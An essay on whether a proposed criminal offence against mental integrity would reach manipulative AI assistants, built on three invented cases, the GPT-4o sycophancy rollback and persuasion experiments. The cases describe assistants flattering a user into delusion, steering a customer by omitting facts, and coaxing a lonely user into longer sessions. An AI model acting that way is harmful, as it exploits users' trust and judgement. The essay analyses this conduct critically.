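# Would a criminal offence against mental integrity cover manipulative AI assistants?

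## The question, the assistants and three test cases

Mental integrity is a person's interest in keeping their mind free from significant interference they have not consented to. Criminal law protects the body against almost any unwanted touch, but it protects the mind only partially, mainly through offences such as fraud and threats. In 2014 the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a new crime of severely interfering with another person's mind, either by undermining their mental control (the capacity to examine, accept or reject what influences their thoughts and decisions) or by exploiting an existing mental weakness. The crime would protect a broader right to mental self-determination. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) describe this right as including "freedom from mental manipulations" and from severe interferences by the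 state and third parties.

Bublitz and Merkel proposed the offence eight years before ChatGPT was released, and AI assistants are now an obvious case to apply it to. They hold long, private conversations with people about purchases, quarrels, illness and loneliness, and companies can tune them to persuade people, please them or keep them talking. Some of that influence looks like manipulation, which roughly means influencing a person other than by giving them reasons they can assess, though scholars dispute the exact definition. Whether any of it would be a crime under the proposal depends on what a prosecutor could prove and about whom.

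### What a prosecutor has to prove

Some crimes consist of conduct alone. Drunk driving, for example, is an offence even if nobody is hurt. Other crimes also require a result. Severely interfering with a mind would be one of these, because nobody would be guilty unless something happened in the victim's mind.

Suppose a man slips a sedative into a colleague's coffee and she collapses. The conduct is putting the drug in the cup, the result is the harm that the statute names, here her loss of consciousness, and causation is the link between them. A court normally asks whether she would have collapsed without the drug, and then whether some later event, such as her own free and informed decision to take more pills, makes it wrong to attribute the result to him.

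The mental element is what the accused must have intended, known or disregarded. The man acts with intent if he wants her to collapse. He is reckless if he knows there is an unjustified risk that she will and goes ahead anyway. He is negligent if he fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, but negligence is seldom enough for a serious crime. Each statute specifies which of these states of mind is enough. The accused may also have a defence, for instance that the colleague agreed to take the drug or that someone forced the accused to act.

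In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the prosecution must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. German courts phrase the rule differently but also give the accused the benefit of the doubt. The court must therefore acquit if causation remains in doubt, even when the evidence of conduct and result is overwhelming.

A civil claim for compensation is easier to win than a criminal prosecution. In common-law systems, the claimant only has to show that each point is more likely than not. A judge who is 70% sure that a chatbot caused a breakdown would find for the claimant on causation but would have to acquit in a criminal trial. Negligence is often enough for civil liability, and some product liability laws do not require even that. Criminal law requires more because a conviction brands the accused as a wrongdoer and can send a person to prison, while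 a company that loses a civil case usually just pays money.

### How an assistant comes to influence its users

Every current assistant runs on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The developer trains the model, and the operator builds it into a product and gives it instructions. One company may do both. Some effects on users do not come from a decision by either. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that human-like qualities often arise without deliberate design, because the system works through human language. But three kinds of decision do steer an assistant's influence.

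**The operator's instructions.** An operator writes a system prompt, a text that the software places before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. It can give the assistant a name and a manner, restrict its topics, or tell it which product to recommend. The operator decides the aim, but the developer has already decided how readily the model follows such prompts and which uses its terms forbid. The model then writes the replies, which nobody at either company reads in advance. The system prompt does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so the behaviour it produces stops if the operator deletes it.

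**Training on ratings.** This method changes the model itself. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's outline of how it updates ChatGPT. The company starts with a base model already trained on a large amount of text, then fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from paid raters, from a second model trained to predict what raters prefer, or from users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the company starts with written principles and teaches the model to apply them with the help of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

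The developer decides which signals to use and how much weight each carries, while a rater decides only whether one answer is better than another. The model learns a general tendency to produce the sort of answer that scored well. If people reward agreement, that tendency will include sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests), even if no one chose it.

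On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". The company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that a new reward signal built on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect stronger, as The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* recounts, and the company had run no targeted tests for excessive agreeableness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off",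 but favourable results from trials with users persuaded OpenAI to launch.

Developers can also deliberately use the same techniques to influence people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness more than making them larger did.

**Product choices driven by retention figures.** Product teams track how many users come back the next day or the next month, and how long they stay. To raise those figures, they run A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to random groups of users, and keep the version that scores better. The feature might be a notification, a voice, or the assistant's reply when a user says goodbye. Staff choose the versions and the measure of success, and users' behaviour determines which version wins. The model may learn nothing from the test,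 because the company can put the winning version in the model's instructions or the app's code. The model learns only if the company also uses the retention data as a reward in training.

Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product to increase how long or how often people use it. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), lists sycophancy, prolonged conversations and weak ways of ending them among the design features associated with emotional harm. It adds that there is little scientific evidence yet of a causal connection across whole populations.

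### How many people confide in chatbots

About half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 people. In the same survey, only 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

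Other published figures are larger, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. In May 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counted 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". It included anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, of which entertainment was by far the most common. Only 20% of this group had turned to a chatbot when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

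British surveys need the same care. AISI found that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports a similar figure of 31%, but this is a share of regular users of language models rather than of all adults. The habit is more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. These users were lonelier on average, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to the AI or the AI had affected their social lives.

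Most of this happens on general-purpose products. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around artificial characters. JCOTS concludes that it makes no sense for policy to separate "AI companions" from ordinary chatbots that people use for company.

In the Elon group, 35% of users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, 27% that it wanted to keep them talking, 15% that it made them feel less in touch with reality, and 6% that it discouraged them from talking with other people. These are impressions and do not measure harm, but they show that a fair number of users would recognise the experiences described in the second and third cases below.

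### The three cases

The people, companies and figures in these cases are invented. All three users are adults who know that they are talking to a machine.

**The sales case.** Joan is 67 and has mild hearing loss and no history of mental illness. She visits the website of a hearing-aid retailer, where an assistant answers customers' questions. The retailer is the operator and rents the model from a separate developer. It has instructed the assistant to recommend the premium aid at £3,200, not to mention the £1,100 basic aid unless the customer asks for something cheaper, and to connect the premium aid with whatever customers say about their lives. Joan writes that she doesn't catch what her grandchildren say at the table.

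Over the next 25 minutes the assistant tells her that the premium aid has the shop's best test results for speech against background noise, that most buyers report easier family meals, and that people with untreated hearing loss tend to become more isolated. These statements are all true, but the assistant leaves out that, according to the retailer's own fitting guide, the two aids perform alike for mild hearing loss. Joan does not ask about cheaper models and buys the premium aid on credit. Three months later, when it is too late to return it, an audiologist tells her that the basic one would have worked just as well for her. She is angry and ashamed and sleeps badly for a few weeks, but no doctor diagnoses an illness. She also puts off other large purchases because she no longer trusts her judgement.

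The retailer's managers wrote the instructions and had the fitting guide. They also saw the premium aid's share of sales rise from 20% to 34% after the assistant launched. The developer's terms forbid deceptive uses, and nobody at the developer saw the instructions.

**The agreeable-assistant case.** Karl is 41 and uses a general-purpose assistant whose developer also runs the product. His employer dismissed him in January, and he has slept badly since. In February he tells his brother that his former colleagues are talking about him. He has no psychiatric diagnosis. In March the developer releases an update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

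Karl first asked the assistant for help with an appeal against his dismissal. Now he spends about two hours a night telling it about a van in his street, callers who hang up, and a neighbour who he thinks is reporting to his old employer. The assistant tells him that he is noticing a pattern most people would miss. Twice he asks whether he might be imagining it, and both times it replies that doubt is natural but that the details fit together. It once suggests seeing a doctor, but when Karl objects, it apologises and drops the subject. A memory feature carries his suspicions into each new conversation. In the tenth week after the update, he confronts the neighbour and then barricades himself in his flat. He spends three weeks in hospital, where psychiatrists diagnose a delusional disorder.

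In a trial before the release, users had rated the update more highly than the old version. Two testers had written that it agreed too readily, and nobody had tested how it answered people who believed they were being persecuted. In the fourth week, support staff passed on 40 complaints that the assistant was feeding users' suspicions. Managers opened a review but left the update in place until the ninth week. No employee read Karl's conversations or wanted the model to confirm anyone's delusions.

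**The companion case.** Ines is 26 and has moved to a new city for work. She signs up for a companion app, again from a company that is both developer and operator, and ticks a box in its questionnaire to say that she often feels lonely. The company is testing three replies to users who say goodbye. The first is a plain good night, the second tells the user that the companion had been about to share something, and the third tells the user that it will wait alone until they return. The company judges each reply by the share of users who send another message within ten minutes. The plain reply gets 11% and the second gets 31%. The company makes the second reply the default by adding it to the model's instructions, without any new training.

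Ines usually stays when she gets it. Over eight months her use grows from half an hour a day to more than three hours, much of it after midnight. She gives up a weekly climbing session with two friends and stops answering their messages, although one of them moves away during this time. The app never tells her to avoid anyone. Her doctor notes low mood and poor sleep but finds no mental disorder.

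The company's analysts had reported that the winning reply worked best on users who had ticked the loneliness box. A product manager asked for a study of how those users were doing, and her superiors postponed it twice. The company never measured anything about its users' lives outside the app. Ines says that the companion got her through the winter and that she would not want to lose it.

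## What Bublitz and Merkel would make punishable

Bublitz and Merkel wrote mainly with drugs and brain devices in mind, but their complaint about the law is general. They find it strange that cutting someone's hair or touching them firmly may be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. Criminal laws usually cover mental injuries only if they amount to an illness. English prosecutors, for instance, can charge a psychiatric illness as bodily harm, but not fear or distress alone. Bublitz and Merkel are most concerned that the law does even less about influence that changes a decision without making anyone ill. Joan, for example, paid £2,100 more than she needed to, which is not a medical injury. One exception they cite is a French offence of abusing a person's weakness.

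One reason lawyers once left the mind unprotected was that they thought nobody could interfere with it. In 1942 a justice of the US Supreme Court wrote in Jones v. Opelika that even a tyrannical government could not control what went on inside a person's head. Merkel put that line on a slide for the 2018 conference of Germany's national ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2018), and added that it was no longer true. Lawyers also doubted that a court could ever establish what had happened in someone's mind. In passages that Douglas and Forsberg quote, Bublitz and Merkel reply that brain science has weakened both beliefs, because new devices can alter mental states and new measurements can help to detect them.

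### Three examples

In one of Bublitz and Merkel's examples, a restaurant spikes its customers' drinks with a substance that makes them hungrier. They cite research on ghrelin, a hormone that increases appetite, and note that food experts have accused some companies of adding appetite stimulants to their products. In another example, an online shop shows visitors subliminal images, which they see without noticing. In a third, someone secretly alters a person's brain activity through an electrode already implanted in the brain. Surgeons implant such electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and security researchers warned in 2009 that the devices might not be safe from tampering.

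The victims in these cases suffer little or no physical harm. The diner eats more, the shopper buys more, and both believe they simply felt like it. A prosecutor who must show an injury therefore has very little evidence.

Laws against unwanted touching would cover some of this conduct, but not a case that Douglas and Forsberg describe. A budding neuroscientist notices that her housemate has a sore leg. She creeps into the housemate's room and holds magnets just above the scalp, which dulls the pain for several days by changing activity in the brain. She never touches the housemate, and she leaves the housemate more comfortable. Most people would still say she had done something wrong, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning the mind.

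### Direct and indirect interventions

Bublitz and Merkel sort interventions by how they reach the mind. Under their definition, quoted in Ligthart (2025), *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, an intervention is indirect if the person takes it in through the senses and then processes it psychologically, whether or not they notice it. A direct intervention reaches the brain by another route and works through a physical or chemical reaction. The spiked drink and the electrode are direct, while the subliminal image is indirect because it enters through the eyes.

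The route matters because it affects how much control people have over the influence. Someone who hears a sales pitch can think about it, question it or walk away before it changes what they want. A subliminal image leaves much less room for this, since nobody can argue with something they have not noticed. A drug leaves hardly any, because it may change a person's mood whatever they think of it.

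This is why the offence has to treat direct and indirect interventions differently. A direct intervention skips the stage at which a person could resist, so it undermines mental control almost by its nature. A prosecutor would have little to argue about the means used, and the trial would centre on consent, severity and the other elements. Indirect interventions include the words and images with which people routinely persuade, disappoint, flatter and frighten one another. A law that made all of this suspect would be unworkable, so an indirect intervention becomes criminal only if something further is wrong with it. In a later passage that Ligthart quotes, Bublitz says the right protects only against interference that is unreasonable in a "highly cooperative, interactive, and communicative society".

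Bublitz and Merkel class all conscious communication as indirect intervention, which includes everything an assistant writes or speaks to its user. A system prompt or a reward signal changes what the assistant produces, but doesn't give it a new way to affect the user's brain. Joan, Karl and Ines all read what influenced them, so the proposal can cover their cases only under its stricter requirements for indirect interventions.

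Several philosophers doubt that it matters so much whether an influence is direct or indirect. Ligthart reports Neil Levy's argument that indirect influences also often bypass a person's control, and cause far more injustice and harm overall than direct ones. Jesper Ryberg makes a similar point using Daniel Kahneman's work on how much of human judgement is fast and automatic. People can sometimes control what they perceive, but quite often they cannot. Bublitz defended the distinction again in *Why Means Matter*, arguing that it rests neither on a crude separation of mind from brain nor on the idea that some interventions are more natural than others.

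For AI assistants, the critics' argument threatens the proposal less than it seems to, because if words can bypass a person's judgement as effectively as a drug, that is a reason to cover more conversations than the proposal already does. The critics do weaken the presumption that a conversation leaves its listener in control. Douglas has moved to a different test. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'*, he argues in his 2026 book *Protecting Minds* that people have a right against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Under that test, a pill and an image could be treated alike.

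### The duty at the centre of the proposal

Ligthart also quotes the sentence from which the offence follows. It requires everyone to refrain from "interventions severely interfering with another's mental integrity", whether by "undermining mental control" or by "exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses". A person can be liable for an indirect intervention only if it works in one of these two ways.

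The subliminal images in the online shop are the plainest example of undermining control. Exploiting a weakness means using something already there, such as grief, illness or loneliness. The person exploiting it need not have created it or said anything that would sway a stranger. *Enslaving Minds* later applied a similar idea to freedom of thought. The same conduct may both undermine control and exploit a weakness, but the word "or" means that either is enough.

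This duty does not use the word "manipulation", which is an advantage because the definition of manipulation is disputed. In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, Douglas gives that dispute as one reason to distinguish manipulation from mental interference. He imagines a neuroscientist who secretly adjusts someone's beliefs with brain stimulation. On some accounts, she manipulates her victim only if the new belief is false, irrational or otherwise open to criticism, but she has plainly interfered with the victim's mind even if the belief is true. A prosecutor under the proposal could avoid the dispute over manipulation but would have to define mental control.

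Consent also matters. *The various faces of vulnerability* describes the right behind the duty as both a freedom from significant interference without consent and a freedom to shape one's own mind, including with drugs or brain stimulation. An adult who chooses a companion app because it cheers her up is using the second freedom, and Ines could say that she did this. But people can consent only to influences they know about, and Ines does not know that the company chose the companion's farewell because it kept users talking.

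The interference must also be severe. Bublitz has since written of a threshold of seriousness, and of substantive changes to mental functioning, capacities or important mental states. This threshold excludes passing irritation and most bad moods. It does not obviously require an illness, and it may not require harm in the ordinary sense, since a person whose political convictions had been secretly changed might feel well.

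The wording of the duty does not specify what mental state the offence requires. Bublitz and Merkel's opening complaint is about suffering that someone causes deliberately. Both work in German criminal law, which punishes only intentional conduct unless a statute expressly extends to negligence. Under German law, a person who sees that a result may well follow and accepts it acts with intent, even without wanting the result. Bublitz and Merkel also quote a Swiss commission's narrower 1999 draft of a law against manipulation by sects, which covered repeated and systematic acts "aimed at" impairing someone's capacity for autonomous judgement or making them dependent. The choice between the German definition of intent and the Swiss wording would matter a great deal to a company that noticed a danger and carried on.

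Bublitz and Merkel concede that terms such as "negative interferences" are heavily value-laden and need more work, but they reply that no definition could settle every case in advance and that lawyers routinely give abstract words a meaning by applying them to particular facts. They claim to offer only starting points and principles, not a finished statute. The reply is partly reasonable, since "dishonest" and "cruel" aren't precise words either. But courts have had centuries of cases on dishonesty and almost none on mental control, so the first defendants would learn what the offence covered only through their own trials.

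### Why they do not leave it to civil claims

Bublitz and Merkel note that a victim might instead sue for compensation under tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful injuries. They found that many countries restrict such claims much as criminal law does, for instance by requiring "nervous shock" or a physical symptom. They add that a model code for Europe would count mental injury only if it amounted to a medical condition. The American claim for emotional distress is the widest they found. Mental manipulation did not seem to them to be an issue in tort law anywhere.

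Even if a legislature fixed all that, Bublitz and Merkel would still object that civil damages deter too little. In many European countries, a civil court can make a wrongdoer pay for the loss but cannot add a sum as punishment. Joan's retailer would owe her perhaps £2,100. If most customers never find out, and most of those who do never sue, the retailer can pay the few who win and still profit.

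The argument works against compensation that only covers one person's loss, but it is weaker against other non-criminal measures. A regulator that can fine a company a share of its turnover also deters misconduct, and it doesn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Tort law's shortcomings are a reason to add some sanction, but showing that the sanction should be a criminal conviction takes a further argument.

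### Whether the crime needs a right behind it

Bublitz and Merkel ask readers to imagine a government with devices that could change citizens' desires and beliefs without pain or lengthy indoctrination. They say the government obviously must not be free to use these devices, so people must have a right that protects them against such use. Douglas and Forsberg think this conclusion doesn't follow, because the government's conduct could be wrong simply because it would usually do more harm than good. For example, a state acts wrongly if it wastes a fortune on a useless monument, even though it violates no citizen's rights by doing so.

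Douglas and Forsberg offer a better argument in its place, which imagines two baristas. One thinks a regular customer looks low and secretly slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. The other thinks her customer looks wheezy and secretly slips in a mild asthma drug, which helps him breathe. Both interfere with the customer's body in the same way and to about the same degree. If giving the antidepressant still seems worse, or wrong in a different way, the most likely explanation is a separate duty not to interfere with other people's minds. Douglas and Forsberg add that brainwashing seems wrong although it hardly affects the body. But they do not claim to have established the right, and they leave open whether a country should protect it through criminal or civil law.

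A legislature could create the crime without deciding whether it protects a right or prevents harm. Drunk driving is a crime, even though nobody thinks a drunk driver on an empty road has violated anyone's rights. But the choice affects what the crime covers. If its purpose is to prevent harm, a prosecutor should have to prove some harm, and the barista with the antidepressant has a fair defence in her customer's good mood. If it protects a right, the good mood is no defence, because she was not entitled to change how her customer felt.

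### How far mental integrity reaches

The offence also depends on what counts as mental integrity. Ligthart compares three answers in human rights law and finds two inadequate.

The Mental Control View holds that people have a right to control their own minds, and Ligthart places Bublitz and Merkel close to it. He objects that control may explain why the right exists but does little to identify which influences infringe it. Nobody has full control of their own mind. Bublitz and Merkel observe that people cannot concentrate at will or drop a belief just by wanting to, and Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) add in *The Right to Personal Integrity* that people cannot decide whom to love. Zohny and colleagues therefore take control to mean only freedom from interference by others. That definition may be enough for a right, but it would make the offence circular, since the crime would be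 to interfere with people by undermining their freedom from interference. For the offence to work, mental control has to be a capacity that a court can find intact or damaged.

On the Direct Harmful Interference View, which Ligthart takes from Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, a threat to mental integrity must involve direct access to the brain's signals, happen without informed consent and result in physical or psychological harm. No chatbot could meet the first condition, so the cases of Joan, Karl and Ines would not qualify. Ligthart rejects this condition because the law already applies more broadly. For example, the European Court of Human Rights has held that defamatory statements and sexual photographs in the media harmed the psychological integrity of the person concerned.

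A test based on harm would cover some acts that violate no right and miss others that seem to. In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, Zohny and colleagues give the example of a person whose loved one sincerely calls them a disappointment. The words may be devastating, but nobody has a right never to hear them. A weak electric current secretly used to make someone more empathetic might harm nobody, but it would still look like a clear infringement.

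Ligthart prefers the Significant Mental Interference View, on which the right to mental integrity protects against any sufficiently serious interference, by whatever route. Douglas and Forsberg explain the threshold by comparison with the body, where waving a hand near someone's arm and making the hairs quiver infringes no right because the effect is too slight. They also think the means matter, since a persuasive argument can change a mind a great deal without infringing any right. This view clearly reaches assistants. It may also reach some familiar products, because Douglas and Forsberg suggest that endless newsfeeds and the random rewards in computer games might count as mental interference. But they say the same of a cafeteria that puts its healthier food at eye level, which few people would want to criminalise.

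Ligthart gives four replies to the objection that such a threshold is too vague and too wide. Human rights law contains many open terms, which judges develop case by case. Human rights mostly bind states, so they seldom apply to everyday dealings between citizens. People implicitly consent to many influences, such as when they choose to read the news or keep listening to an argument. Finally, a court that finds an infringement can still hold that it was justified.

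These replies work for a human right, but not all of them carry over to a crime. A crime applies to private people and companies from the start, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee what they will be punished for. Judges can work out the limits of "private life" gradually because the state is the party held liable, but if they worked out the limits of "severe interference" the same way, someone would go to prison in the process. Only the point about consent carries over largely unchanged. The offence therefore has to be narrower than the right, with a higher threshold and a more precise description of the forbidden means.

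Later work has applied the right to mental self-determination to software. In *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, Faraoni argues for recognising this right against systems that use extensive information about a person to manipulate them. Recognising it would not by itself make such manipulation a crime.

### A checklist for the three cases

Causation and defences come from general criminal law, and the other elements from the proposal and the debate about it. To convict someone for what an assistant did to its user, a court would have to be satisfied on each of these points:

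1. The accused influenced the user's mind. With an assistant, the influence is indirect, through what the user reads or hears.
2. The user did not validly consent to that influence, knowing enough about it for the consent to count.
3. The influence either undermined the user's mental control or exploited a mental weakness that the user already had.
4. This influence caused the change in the user's mind, and no later event makes it wrong to attribute the change to the accused.
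5. The accused had the required mental element. Intent is enough, and the legislature would have to decide whether recklessness is too.
6. The interference was severe, going well beyond a passing mood or an ordinary regret.
7. The accused has no justification or other defence.

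## Deciding whether a conversation undermined mental control

Joan has no obvious mental weakness to exploit, so the sales case depends almost entirely on whether the assistant undermined her mental control. The assistant influenced her only through words, so the prosecutor has to show that something was wrong with those words or with how they affected her.

The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that the other person can scrutinise. It defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening that person's capacity to reason. The researchers consider manipulation always harmful in itself ("process harm"), whether or not it also leads the person to act against their interests ("outcome harm").

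Those definitions settle the easy cases, but much ordinary influence falls between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and exaggerating the merits of one option, and every theory it reviews has trouble with some of them. The proposed offence avoids that dispute, but a court would still need a test for when a person has lost mental control. The philosophers' theories suggest three possible tests: whether the influence bypassed reasoning, whether it was hidden, and whether it gradually weakened the person's capacity to reflect.

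Three examples help to compare the tests. In the first, an assistant gives a tenant accurate figures and sound reasons for supporting a housing scheme. In the second, a cigarette advertisement shows a rugged cowboy and makes no claim about cigarettes. In the third, an assistant, following its instructions from an insurer, tells a customer that it has come to think of her as a friend and would hate to see her choose the wrong insurance.

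### Influence that bypasses reasoning

Taken literally, this test covers only influences that bypass the person's deliberation entirely. Subliminal images would meet the test if they worked as well as people imagine. Almost nothing in a chat would, because the user reads it and thinks about it. None of the Stanford Encyclopedia's ten tactics meets the test. But if the test covers every non-rational influence, it includes graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview.

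Douglas's test of insensitivity to reasons falls between these two versions. *Protecting Minds* gives the example of the loot box, a bundle of unpredictable prizes in a computer game, which conditions players to keep playing. A player may know that the next box is probably worthless and still want to open it.

A court could apply the test by asking what would have happened if the person had learned of a good reason against the change. The tenant would presumably drop her support for the housing scheme if she found out that the figures were wrong, so the argument did not bypass her reasoning. A smoker can know that cigarettes cause cancer and still be drawn to them by the cowboy advertising, which suggests that the advertising did bypass reasoning. The claim of friendship is harder to classify, because the customer might ignore the insurance advice once she knew about the instructions, but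 she might well remain fond of the assistant.

On Douglas's account, the cowboy counts as worse than the false friend, which is awkward for a criminal lawyer. Douglas has two answers. First, he is describing a moral right, as he makes clear in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New Book*, and many moral wrongs are not crimes. Second, he thinks some interferences are much worse than others. In the blog post *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, Douglas (2026) suggests that the wrong may depend on how important the altered mental state is. A state can be important because much else depends on it, like a belief that science is reliable, or because the person treasures it, like an attachment to a friend who died long ago. A taste for one brand of cigarettes is seldom important in either way.

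Douglas is unsure whether knock-on effects count. In his example, someone secretly gives a gloomy person a mood-lifting drug, and the person then develops a passion for model trains. A court would soon have to decide this question in cases like Karl's, where his suspicion of one neighbour became dangerous because of what he went on to believe and do.

### Influence that is hidden

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. Elsewhere they add that the person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Prosecutors would like this test, because a secret instruction to an assistant is a document they can show to a court. Under this test, the false friend counts as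 manipulation but the cowboy does not, at least insofar as everyone can see he is selling cigarettes.

But much manipulation is open. People usually notice when someone is nagging them or trying to make them feel guilty. Some influence that leaves a person's judgement intact also fails the test. If a property company had secretly commissioned the argument for the housing scheme, the tenant would have lost one reason to be cautious, but she could still check every figure.

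The philosopher Alan Strudler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, has a narrower version, in which an influence is manipulative if it changes what a person does only because the person is unaware of how it works. The question is then whether concealment caused the change in behaviour, and an experiment on shopping bears directly on that.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. Only slightly more people, 26.8%, chose one when a chatbot showed those books first, but the figure rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. Another group saw "Sponsored" labels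 and a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and 55.5% of them still chose one. The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% could easily be due to chance.

If concealment had caused most of the effect, the warning should have greatly reduced it. It didn't, so a prosecutor relying on Strudler's test would struggle to make a case based on these buyers. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it promoted the books less heavily and its success rate fell to 40.7%, though only about 15% of users noticed any bias.

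Salvi and colleagues reasonably argue that the labels failed because people saw that a book was sponsored but did not realise that the chatbot was slanting everything it said about the other books. A fuller disclosure might work better. Yet even after the researchers explained the whole experiment, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about five percentage points.

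### Influence that wears down judgement

The remaining test is whether the influence left the person less able to reflect. It fits the proposal well because it is about damage to mental control itself. Gaslighting is the clearest example, since the victim learns to distrust her own judgement and rely on the manipulator's. Persistent nagging can have a similar effect by exhausting a person's resistance.

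Neither usually happens in a single exchange, so a court would have to look at the whole course of the conversations. Keese and Leiser (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*, propose a framework that does this. They are writing about the human right to freedom of thought, and they argue that covert online influence interferes with it only when it affects a person's mental autonomy "in a sufficiently global manner". They judge this by four factors:

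- whether the influence, or whoever was behind it, was hidden;
- whether the person belonged to a vulnerable group, or the other side had much more information or power;
- whether the influence targeted thoughts of a certain seriousness, coherence and importance, or mental processes closely tied to a person's freedom to act;
- how often the influence occurred and how long it lasted.

The housing argument does not damage the tenant's judgement, and a single cigarette advertisement or false claim of friendship does little damage. But if the assistant repeats its claim of friendship every night for months, the customer may stop checking its advice with anyone else, and by then she has lost some of her ability to reject that advice.

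Lasting damage cannot be a requirement, however. Diners at the restaurant that spikes its drinks think normally again the next morning, and Bublitz and Merkel want the offence to cover them. Growing reliance is also not enough by itself, since people come to rely on their doctors and accountants without being victims of a crime.

The best reading of the proposal therefore combines the first and third tests. Words undermine mental control if they leave the user unable, in practice, to examine or reject their influence, either because that influence works regardless of what the user knows or because it has worn down the user's judgement. Concealment is evidence of this but does not prove it. Keese and Leiser's factors likewise help show how badly the user's control was damaged.

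### How far conversations with AI move people

The experiments so far give a court no reason to presume that chatbot users had lost mental control. A court might presume this if chatbots changed minds as reliably as a sedative puts people to sleep.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, published in Science as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three studies, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Models trying to persuade moved people by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of those conversations remained.

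A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had time to prepare and were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The models were more persuasive by 4.6 points. Five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

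Conversations can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, which tested whether participants would sign a real petition using their own name and email address. In the second experiment, people a model had tried to persuade were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with one about a neutral topic. The comparison with expert humans included a similar test, in which people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

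Akbulut and colleagues used a tougher comparison. They had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider questions about public policy, investment or health, either by talking to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or by reading cards with one-sided arguments. The model was clearly more effective than the cards on investment and somewhat more effective on policy. Results on health were mixed, and in one version of the experiment the cards were better at strengthening opinions people already held. The researchers measured these effects immediately after the session.

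An average shift of ten points is large for a conversation of about ten minutes, but it falls far short of loss of control, and most of it fades. Some individuals may have been affected much more strongly than the average. None of the experiments resembles Karl's or Ines's situation, because the participants were mostly paid volunteers in short sessions, and no researcher followed people who talked to the same assistant every night for months.

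### What does the persuading

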